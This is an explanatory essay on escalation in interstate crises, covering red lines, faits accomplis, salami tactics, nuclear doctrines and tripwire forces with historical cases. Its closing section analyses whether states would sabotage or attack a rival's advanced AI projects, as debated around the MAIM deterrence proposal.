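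After its defeats in autumn 2022, Russia mobilised reservists, annexed Ukrainian territory and began a campaign to cut off civilians' electricity in winter, all of which count as escalation on the usual definition. The bridge explosion may have been only the occasion for the attacks on the power grid, since Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia had begun preparing them several days earlier. But defeat on the battlefield clearly made Putin willing to do things he had avoided for the first seven months of the war. Limited setbacks were enough to make Russia escalate conventionally against Ukraine, but its threshold for using nuclear weapons or going to war with NATO was evidently much higher.

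### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, publicly promised to pursue the attackers and their backers. India also suspended a treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

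Early on 7 May, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it said terrorist groups used. It described the strikes as "non-escalatory" and said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. Some of the sites were in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland. Pakistan reported 31 civilian deaths in the strikes and the shelling that followed, and said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India later admitted losing some but did not say how many.

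Both sides then widened their targets. They exchanged artillery fire and sent drones across the border, and India attacked air defences around Lahore. On 10 May India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the army's headquarters and the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same day. That afternoon the two armies agreed to stop. Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, but India insisted that the two countries had arranged it directly. Pakistan reported 40 civilians and 11 members of its armed forces killed, and India reported at least 21 civilians and five soldiers killed.

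The case is hard to explain on the survival view because neither country's existence nor either government was in danger when the fighting began. India had suffered a terrible but limited loss, and it responded by bombing Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state that is deliberately vague about when it would use its nuclear weapons. Pakistan could have responded only with a complaint to the United Nations, but it retaliated against a much stronger neighbour, even though India had designed its strikes to be easy to absorb.

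The number of deaths does not explain India's decision either. In 2008 gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India did not use military force. After an attack killed 19 soldiers in 2016, it sent troops a short way across the Line of Control in Kashmir. In 2019, after a bomb killed 40 paramilitary police, its aircraft struck inside Pakistan. In 2025 it went further again, and by then it had moved far beyond the limit on air power it had observed at Kargil in 1999.

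This progression suggests Indian leaders had learned that terrorist attacks continued when India held back, and that the 2019 air strikes had not led to a major war. Restraint therefore looked more harmful and force less dangerous. Public anger and Modi's promise also made it politically risky to do nothing. India's critical risk may not have been very high, because its leaders probably thought the chance of a large war was small.

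Defenders of the survival view can point to how the fighting ended. Neither army tried to seize territory, and the two sides stopped within hours of the attacks on air bases, when further escalation would have brought them nearer to Pakistan's nuclear forces. Fear for national survival may well have limited how far they escalated, but it does not explain why two governments that could have avoided force altogether went as far as they did.

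After the ceasefire, India announced that it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. The Indian government called the explosion terrorism but did not attack Pakistan in the weeks that followed.

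## How red lines are drawn and whether tripwire forces deter

When India announced that it would treat future terrorist attacks as acts of war, it did not say how large an attack would have to be or how it would establish who was responsible. Those gaps in its red line made it easier for the government to hold back after the Red Fort explosion, but they also leave room for a hostile state to sponsor attacks that are small or hard to trace.

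### Moving around a line

The political scientist Dan Altman bases his theory of crises on gaps of this kind. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which a challenger looks for something it can take without firing on its rival, while the defender draws red lines to prevent this. The challenger can win without persuading anyone that it would fight, whereas most bargaining models treat a crisis as a test of how much risk each side will bear.

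*Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?* (Altman 2018) uses armed robbery to distinguish brute force, coercion and the fait accompli. A robber uses brute force if he shoots a man and takes his wallet, coercion if he threatens to shoot him unless he hands it over, and a fait accompli if he grabs it and bets that the man will not attack to get it back. Iraq used brute force against Kuwait in 1990, Germany coerced Czechoslovakia into giving up the Sudetenland in 1938, and Russia took Crimea by fait accompli in 2014.

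Altman identifies four weaknesses that a challenger can exploit in a red line. Attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons provide an example of each.

- An arbitrary line has nothing to distinguish an act just beyond it from one just short of it. The 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to hold 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Iran passed that figure in July 2019, after the United States had left the agreement, and nobody was going to start a war over the first extra kilogram.
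- An imprecise line leaves the two sides free to disagree about where it runs. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a weapon Israel had neither tested nor announced would not count.
- An unverifiable line is one that a rival can cross without the defender being able to tell. Design work on a warhead, for example, needs only a few people and an ordinary building.
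- An incomplete line leaves open another route to the same end. A ban on extracting plutonium from reactor fuel does not stop a state from enriching uranium for a bomb.

All four weaknesses appeared in the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, which is one of Altman's two main cases, along with the Cuban missile crisis. The United States, Britain and France held the western half of a city deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. They had a written agreement with Moscow on three air corridors to the city but none on roads and railways, so their right to use the land routes was imprecise. The CIA's *On the Front Lines of the Cold War* recounts that on 30 March 1948 the Soviets announced that they would inspect all Allied traffic through their zone. American officials understood this as a political challenge to their presence in Berlin rather than a threat of war. Further restrictions followed, each only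 slightly worse than the last, so any point at which the Western powers chose to resist would have been arbitrary. Soviet officials blamed some of the closures on technical faults, a claim the West could not easily disprove.

In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, and on 24 June the Soviets cut every land link to Berlin. The Nation's *June 24, 1948* describes the blockade as retaliation for the Western plan to introduce the currency in Berlin, where it would probably have spread to the Soviet sector. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* treats the timing as a puzzle, because only the United States had atomic weapons and Moscow could have waited until it had its own. The timing is less puzzling on Altman's account, because the Western commitment to defend the garrison was incomplete. It covered an attack on the soldiers but not a barrier across the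 road that supplied them.

General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy to Berlin, which would have had to shoot its way through or turn back. President Truman chose an airlift. The blockade was incomplete, and the Soviets could close the air corridors only by shooting down unarmed aircraft. They harassed the flights but did not attack them. The aircraft eventually carried about 2.3 million tons of supplies, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Berlin Crises*, conclude that the airlift defeated the blockade and that atomic weapons played no obvious role, since Truman never explicitly threatened to use them. A Western embargo on trade with the Soviet zone probably helped end the blockade.

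Resolve still mattered in Berlin. Stalin left the pilots alone and Truman left the barriers standing only because neither wanted a war. Altman's theory explains well how each side manoeuvred once both had ruled out firing first, but not why they ruled it out.

### Territory taken by fait accompli

Altman counted 112 cases since 1918 in which a state seized part of another state's territory, but only 13 in which a public threat made a state hand land over. Governments may also have yielded to private threats that left no record, but there would have to be a great many of these for the number of successful threats to equal the number of seizures.

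Altman found that two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. These seizures were more likely than others to succeed without causing a war. By Altman's count, states have seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only the Argentine seizure of the Falklands led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases.

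These figures are weaker evidence that states absorb limited setbacks than they appear to be because, as in the crisis data, challengers presumably avoid islands whose owners would fight. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most seizures since 1945 involved small islands or rugged, thinly populated land, usually in long-running disputes. The record is therefore a much weaker guide to what would happen if a state seized a populated town.

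### Salami tactics

A fait accompli becomes more worrying when it may be the first of several. Such a series is known as "salami tactics", a name that comes from Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader who claimed to have sliced away his domestic rivals piece by piece in the 1940s. *Salami Tactics*, a 2021 article in the Texas National Security Review, models the international version. One state decides whether to take something, and its rival then accepts the loss or retaliates, with force or other means such as sanctions. The rival accepts the loss if the harm it would suffer by retaliating outweighs the present and future influence it could expect to save.

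Suppose the slice is worth 10 to the rival, which sees a 20 per cent chance that accepting its loss will lead to further losses of 50. Retaliation would cost 15 and has an even chance of reversing the seizure and preventing the later losses. It would save 10 on average (0.5 × (10 + 10)), which is less than it costs, so the rival accepts. If the rival puts the chance of further losses at 60 per cent, retaliation would save 20 and becomes worthwhile. But if that chance stays at 60 per cent and the taker digs in so well that the chance of reversal falls to 30 per cent, retaliation would save only 12, and the rival accepts again.

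In the model, five conditions favour salami tactics. The article illustrates them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. President James Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt around Baton Rouge, and in 1810 he annexed the area after rebels captured a Spanish fort there. American forces took Mobile in 1813, and General Andrew Jackson seized several more forts in 1818. Spain agreed to cede Florida the following year.

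| Condition | Florida, 1810–19 |
|---|---|
| Retaliation would cost the rival a lot | War could have finished off Spain's collapsing empire, and no European power would help |
| The rival is unlikely to reverse the seizure | By 1818 Spain held only one fort, at St Augustine |
| The seizure costs the taker little | A few agents, local rebels and militias did most of the work, and several garrisons surrendered without a fight |
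| The taker can calm fears of further seizures | American presidents blamed unauthorised actors and offered a fixed border with Spanish Mexico |
| The taker expects further gains | Within six years of renouncing Texas, Washington was trying to move the border |

A state may also act when it expects punishment, if the gain is large and unlikely to be reversed. The article explains Russia's annexation of Crimea this way, since Moscow could foresee sanctions. The cases of Florida and of Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine illustrate the model but do not test it, because they were chosen for their close fit.

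States rarely seize territory from the same state repeatedly in peacetime. Altman's data contain only about seven such sequences since 1918, including Germany in the 1930s, China and India before their war of 1962, and the contest for the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. All except the Spratly contest involved a war or large border battles. Long-standing rivals might have fought anyway, but the pattern suggests that a victim stops treating each loss as small once it sees a series. This supports the view that states respond to what they expect a loss to lead to.

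### Precise lines and vague ones

A precise line gives a rival less excuse for crossing it by mistake and makes a violation easier to prove. The rival also learns how far it can safely go. Suppose a rival can take ten steps, and a state would use force at the eighth. If the state says so, the rival will take seven. If it says only that its patience has limits, a cautious rival may stop after three, but a bold one may take the eighth without knowing that the state will respond with force.

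In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a chart at the United Nations to mark a stage of uranium enrichment beyond which Iran must not go. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, discusses the episode. Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below the amount Israel had in mind, partly by converting some of it into another form, but it continued to install centrifuges. The line seems to have influenced Iran's behaviour without stopping its programme.

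A precise line also constrains the state that draws it. *Thin Red Lines*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS in July 2013, warns that a rival can use a clear line to test whether that state will act. A vague line can still deter, and it leaves the state free to choose when and how to respond. In *When Redlines Fail*, written as Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, Altman and Powers (2022) raised the similar concern that an adversary can ignore a red line, but they advised against giving up red lines altogether.

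States can avoid part of this dilemma by being precise about the forbidden act and vague about the response. NATO's founding treaty, for example, treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but commits each ally only to "such action as it deems necessary". In his study of the red lines of the Cuban missile crisis, Altman found that leaders often combined clear demands with unclear consequences. Similarly, in data on threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000, about 74 per cent of the threats were specific about the demand, but only 47 per cent were specific about the consequences. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often than the others.

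### Nuclear doctrines as stated thresholds

Nuclear doctrines are among the few documents in which states write down their thresholds. Russia published one in June 2020 and a revised version on 19 November 2024, the day Ukraine first fired American long-range missiles into Russia. Pakistan has never published a full doctrine, but General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation that manages its nuclear weapons, described four thresholds to two Italian physicists in an interview they published in 2002. North Korea set out its conditions in a September 2022 law. The table shows whether an outsider could tell that each condition had been met.

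| Source | Condition for nuclear use | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2020 and 2024 | An attack on Russia or its allies with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | Usually |
| Russia, 2020 and 2024 | Reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies | The launch, but not how Russia reads its data |
| Russia, 2020 and 2024 | An attack on sites that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation | The attack, but not how much it weakens retaliation |
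| Russia, 2020 | A conventional attack that puts the state's very existence in jeopardy | No, except in extreme cases |
| Russia, 2024 | A conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus | The loss of land, but not when it becomes critical |
| Russia, 2024 | A massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the border | The crossing, but not what counts as massive |
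| Pakistan, 2002 | India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory | Roughly |
| Pakistan, 2002 | India destroys a large part of its army or air force | Roughly |
| Pakistan, 2002 | India strangles its economy | A blockade, but not when it becomes strangulation |
| Pakistan, 2002 | India destabilises it politically or causes large-scale subversion | No |
| North Korea, 2022 | An attack with weapons of mass destruction, or any attack on its leaders, nuclear command or important strategic sites, that has begun or that it judges imminent | An attack that has begun, but not a judgement that one is coming |
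| North Korea, 2022 | A need to take the initiative in a war or keep it from spreading and dragging on | No |
| North Korea, 2022 | Any other catastrophe for the state and people that leaves no alternative | No |

An attack with nuclear weapons is the clearest condition in the table and the one that least needs announcing. The conditions for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons are much less clear, and they matter most to a rival that wants to fight without provoking nuclear use.

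Russia's 2024 revision of its nuclear doctrine lowered the stated threshold for nuclear use from threats to the state's existence to threats to its territorial integrity, which can arise when its existence is not in danger. Ukrainian troops were still in Kursk province when Russia published the new wording, but it did not treat their presence as grounds for nuclear use. In March 2025 it reported shooting down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, but apparently did not consider that attack massive enough to justify nuclear use either. It is therefore hard to tell from the published wording where Russia's threshold is, although the wording may have made Western governments more careful.

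Kidwai's examples of economic strangulation were a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus. India has suspended the Indus treaty, but it lacks the dams to hold back most of the flow. An outsider could see that India had moved closer to one of Pakistan's thresholds, but not how far away it still was. The threshold for destabilisation is even harder to apply, because Pakistan already blames India for separatist violence in the Pakistani province of Balochistan.

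North Korea's law also orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. This is a tripwire in the strict sense, meant to discourage an enemy from trying to win by killing the leadership. But to avoid triggering it, the enemy would have to know which headquarters and communications links belong to the nuclear command, and North Korea has good reason to hide them.

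### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama said that his calculus would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", but he did not say what he would do. Reports of small chemical attacks emerged over the following months. After concluding in June 2013 that the Syrian government had carried out several, the White House promised the rebels more help. The phrase "a whole bunch" set no precise threshold, and each small attack made it harder to justify going to war over the next one.

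On 21 August 2013, government forces fired rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus. The US government estimated 1,429 deaths, though other governments gave much lower minimum figures. Obama decided on air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and he then asked Congress for approval that he seemed unlikely to get. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the treaty banning them, and by June 2014 ships had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

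Many of Obama's critics thought his failure to strike Syria had ruined American credibility. Senator John McCain later linked it to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, though the fall of Ukraine's pro-Russian president days earlier is a more direct explanation. Altman sees the Syrian case differently. He argues that a state that has just crossed a red line fears retaliation for a short time, and that if the state that drew the line acts quickly, it can win concessions in return for not retaliating. A few days of bombing would probably have destroyed far less of Syria's stockpile than the agreement removed.

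Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons after the agreement. In 2014 they used chlorine, which the treaty allowed Syria to keep for industrial purposes but not to use as a weapon. In April 2017 they used sarin again, which showed that the government had kept or remade some, and President Trump responded with 59 cruise missiles. The American threat had won a large concession, but the disarmament plan was incomplete and partly unverifiable, and the Syrian government exploited both weaknesses.

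### Tripwire forces

Schelling based his case for tripwire forces on the West Berlin garrison. He asked what 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do against the Soviet army, and answered that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there. American pride, honour and reputation were at stake with them. Their deaths would make yielding much worse for Washington and so raise its critical risk, the highest chance of war it would accept rather than yield.

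In 2021 the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that forces too small to affect the local balance of power add little to deterrence. They reasoned that soldiers' deaths do not always make a government want to fight, and that even if those deaths would, an attacker may still go ahead, hoping to win before help arrives and then hold a strong defensive position.

Several American cases support the first reason. The United States eventually withdrew its forces from Beirut and Mogadishu after attacks killed American troops there in 1983 and 1993, respectively. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 sailors, but President Franklin Roosevelt did not retaliate, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. But none of these forces was guarding an ally's border against invasion, so the cases are imperfect tests of a tripwire.

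Survey evidence is mixed. Tomz found a larger penalty for backing down once fighting had begun, but 20 Americans had died in that scenario, so the result combines the effect of the deaths with that of the broken threat. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the tripwire idea more directly by asking people about a range of conflicts in which an attacker struck troops stationed abroad. The effect on support for intervention was small, limited to certain scenarios or absent. But a survey cannot reproduce the shock of real deaths, and leaders can stir up or calm the public afterwards.

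Reiter and Poast then examined three attempts at deterrence. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there were up to 20,000, along with about 60,000 South Korean troops, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans thought that 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Kim promised victory within days. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, but insisted that it be quick so that the Americans would not have time to respond.

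The comparison between the two years is suggestive, but other things changed as well. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists won China's civil war that autumn. Reiter and Poast accept that the American withdrawal was not enough by itself to cause the invasion. They also cast doubt on the popular explanation that Dean Acheson encouraged the attack by leaving South Korea out of the American defence perimeter he described in a January 1950 speech. Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a smokescreen, and Stalin still worried about American intervention.

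Reiter and Poast's third case is Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops. The Schlieffen Plan required a rapid march through Belgium. Its author, Alfred von Schlieffen, wrote in 1912 that the march would certainly succeed against the Belgian army alone but would be very difficult if the British army was there. Reiter and Poast infer that a large British force could have prevented the attack and that a token one would not have. Their inference is plausible, but no British government tried either, and Belgium's neutrality made a peacetime garrison politically difficult.

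They also reject the usual reading of West Berlin. Soviet and East German archives show officials discussing refugees, recognition and access to the city, but contain no plan to invade West Berlin. The garrison therefore had no planned attack to deter. A supporter of Schelling could answer that nobody bothers to plan an attack that is obviously too dangerous, and that is hard to rule out from the archives. Reiter made a different objection in a 2025 book. He found that Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe in order to make it harder for themselves to stay out of a war. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, Eisenhower and Kennedy saw that soldiers' deaths might drag them into war and took steps to make such deaths less likely.

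Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, takes a more favourable view, arguing that a small force can deter a conventional invasion without any nuclear threat if the defender's people are nationalistic enough to demand a response if those troops are killed, and the defender can then send much larger forces. He thinks modern states generally meet the first condition. He developed the theory through studies of Chad, Cyprus and Taiwan. In 1983 France sent about 3,000 troops to Chad and drew a line across the desert that Libyan forces were not to cross. Libya stayed in the north but did not launch a full invasion of the south. Slack uses Cyprus, which Turkey invaded in 1974, to show that a tripwire fails when the defender cannot reinforce it.

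Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Reiter and Poast count the few hundred Americans in Korea in 1950 as a tripwire, as American officials did at the time. Slack defines a tripwire as a small combat force, but most of those Americans were advisers. A sceptic could also say that the 3,000 French soldiers in Chad were not a tripwire because, with air support, they were strong enough to change the military balance there.

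Altman recommends tripwires against small seizures of territory, which differ from the invasions that Reiter and Poast studied. A state that wants an island without a war has good reason to choose an empty one, since even a few soldiers would force it to shoot first. Altman considers the absence of Japanese troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, a serious vulnerability. He does not test this recommendation, and he warns that sending troops could itself provoke a crisis. He later found that states have increasingly seized places with few inhabitants and no garrison, which fits his argument, although states may also leave such places empty because they do not value them much.

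Even if tripwires deter invasion, Slack finds that they do not stop a determined rival from using methods that avoid the troops. The Soviets did this in 1948, when they blocked Berlin's supplies but left its garrison alone. NATO has moved away from relying on small forces in the Baltic states. In a 2016 RAND war game, Russian troops reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the alliance has been strengthening its battalions in the Baltic states, and Germany is building up a permanent brigade in Lithuania.

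### What makes a line workable

- It is hard to sidestep. The line follows a boundary that stands out, such as a recognised border, and also covers the other routes to the same gain.
- It is observable. Both sides can tell, before it is too late to respond, whether someone has crossed the line and who did it.
- The rival knows about it before committing itself, as Washington did not with China's warning over Korea.
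- The state that drew it would still want to carry out the response once a rival had crossed it. A modest penalty that a government is clearly willing to impose may deter more than a war it would have to talk its own legislature into.

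## Is a rival's AI lead a setback or a threat to survival?

A government that regards a rival's lead in artificial intelligence (AI) as a limited setback will spend more on its own research to catch up, but one that expects the lead to end its country's independence or its own rule may attack before the lead grows. No government has openly attacked another to slow its AI research, so most of the debate is about what more advanced systems would let a state do. Writers usually distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of work, from superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

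### The case that a lead is fatal

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. In their view, a state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Its rivals also might not survive if it lost control of the system.

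They predicted that states would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and that these threats would deter such bids. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The threats would form an escalation ladder, starting with covert interference and rising to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally hostilities beyond AI. Starting with the mildest steps would give the rival several chances to back down.

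A rival's lead of a few months in AI would not normally justify escalation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the danger comes from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. The leading state's systems might then improve so fast that a small lead became decisive. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. This is the same commitment problem that can cause preventive wars.

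Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims, assuming that the United States is ahead. The first is that China would expect to become almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, which Delaney thinks about 70 per cent likely. The second is that China would then carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims are true. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can think each claim more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

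Delaney counts China as almost powerless if the Communist Party has lost power or if China is no longer a great power. The first loss would end the regime, but a state can survive the second. Britain, for example, ceased to be a first-rank power after 1945 without fighting the countries that had overtaken it.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

James Fearon, whose work on preventive war provides much of the theory behind these fears, thinks they are exaggerated in this case. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that a state can use nuclear weapons on a rival's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weak state that has them is very dangerous to invade. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United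 States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure. Invading it would be no safer if AI made the United States much richer.

Fearon argues that AI could change this only by enabling a state to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. Destroying them would require finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. A smarter AI would not supply information that the attacker lacks, and the defender could confuse the attacker further with decoys and random movements. A near-perfect defence would be even harder to achieve, because a rival could build weapons designed to evade it. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of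 American missile defences.

This argument is strong because a leader considering such an attack would need to be almost certain of success. That certainty seems hard to get, even if a very capable AI system recommended the attack.

This argument does not cover states without nuclear weapons, which could lose their independence to a rival with much better AI. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a possible case. States that fear for their deterrent may also build more nuclear weapons or adopt more dangerous ways of controlling them. He says he has no considered view on the danger of AI systems acting on their own.

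Nuclear weapons also protect a government from foreign armies better than from its own people. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who co-wrote *Dangerous Thresholds*, notes in another chapter of the collection that some enthusiasts expect AGI to let a state manipulate its rivals' politics. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade a whole population of one view, and expects more distrust and division instead. But division may be enough to worry a ruler whose hold on power is weak.

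The earlier formula for critical risk, the highest chance of war a state will accept before it prefers to yield, shows how much this dispute matters. Suppose a government assigns a value of 100 to its rival abandoning a project, 70 to the rival gaining an ordinary lead, −5,000 to the rival coming to dominate it, and −10,000 to a nuclear war. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the project will bring domination, leaving the project alone is worth −437 (0.1 × −5,000 + 0.9 × 70). Its critical risk is then (100 + 437) / (100 + 10,000), or about 5 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that sabotage would only halve the chance of domination.

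| Chance that the project brings domination | Critical risk if sabotage ends the project | Critical risk if sabotage halves the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 25.4% | 14.4% |

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power should place itself near the top row and tolerate its rival's lead. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect governments to end up near the bottom row.

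### What leaders believe

Governments will treat a rival's AI lead as a setback or a threat to survival based on what they believe, and they may be wrong. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than the actual pace and effects of AI progress. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might attack, even if AI could never have disabled it. A government might also dismiss a real danger until it could no longer respond.

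A state will also attack only if it expects the attack to improve its position. Mueller suggests that China may be content to let American companies reach AGI first, because it expects to copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control and use a system built by a private company.

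Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework for estimating the danger. It has four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which a stronger rival makes excessive demands

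According to a passage quoted in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research (Clark, 2025), an attack is most likely if leaders think that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. They must also believe that they can use force without starting a general war that would ruin them anyway. Clark adds that if AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind will feel that they have time to catch up.

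*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the same study, examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This contradicts the usual view that a state that has fallen behind would strike first out of desperation. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly would have better means of attack and could see what it would lose when its rival caught up. It would be acting on what a rival's success might lead to, before suffering any setback.

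There is a little evidence that these beliefs affect what people recommend. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on how Washington should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants' views on whether the first state to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage influenced how seriously they considered options that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about dangers to humanity favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. An exercise cannot reproduce the fear of a real war, and the same people might be more cautious in office.

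American analysts already discuss intervention in public. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might act to stop China from developing AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, has said that the options worth studying include strikes on the Chinese data centres that train and run AI systems. But CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost. Chinese officials who read only the recommendation could conclude that Washington regards a Chinese lead as intolerable.

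### The dispute over red lines

A state willing to attack over a rival's AI project would still have to decide when to do it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours halting the most advanced AI development, addressed this question in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The paper lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on work by Michael Mazarr of RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja answered many of the doubts it raised five months later.

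| Condition for deterrence | MIRI's doubt about MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Automation of AI research advances in small steps | A recursion is the most plausible route to dominance |
| The state can monitor the line | Outsiders cannot easily judge a system's abilities, which may also grow after training | A recursion would probably take months, long enough to notice |
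| The state can communicate the line clearly | *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define it precisely | Talks and mild early sabotage can make it clearer |
| The state is able to carry out its threat | Sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it | Large data centres are exposed, and protecting them takes time |
| The state is willing to carry it out | Open attacks could bring serious escalation | Gradual steps would demonstrate willingness |
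| The threatened harm outweighs the gain | A delay is small beside the prize of dominance | Even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to take unusual risks | No state would seek dominance at any cost if it expected a strong response |

MIRI considers the first three conditions the main weakness. It also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

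Wildeford and Delaney make a similar comparison with nuclear weapons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state can approach superintelligence through a series of small improvements, none of which would seem worth a war. They add that the state might also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

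Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise lines. They point out that nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke an American nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example shows that a vague threat can work, but it also helps Wildeford and Delaney, because if fear of American retaliation protects the power grid, it should help to protect American data centres as well.

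In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja also likened MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Repeated sabotage had not produced a stable balance, even against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Critics also disagree with MAIM about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because a project that nobody can stop is more frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, so neither had much reason to strike first. He thinks a standing threat to strike over ambiguous evidence would make both sides nervous,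 and he doubts that either could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly favour making the American AI industry more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down.

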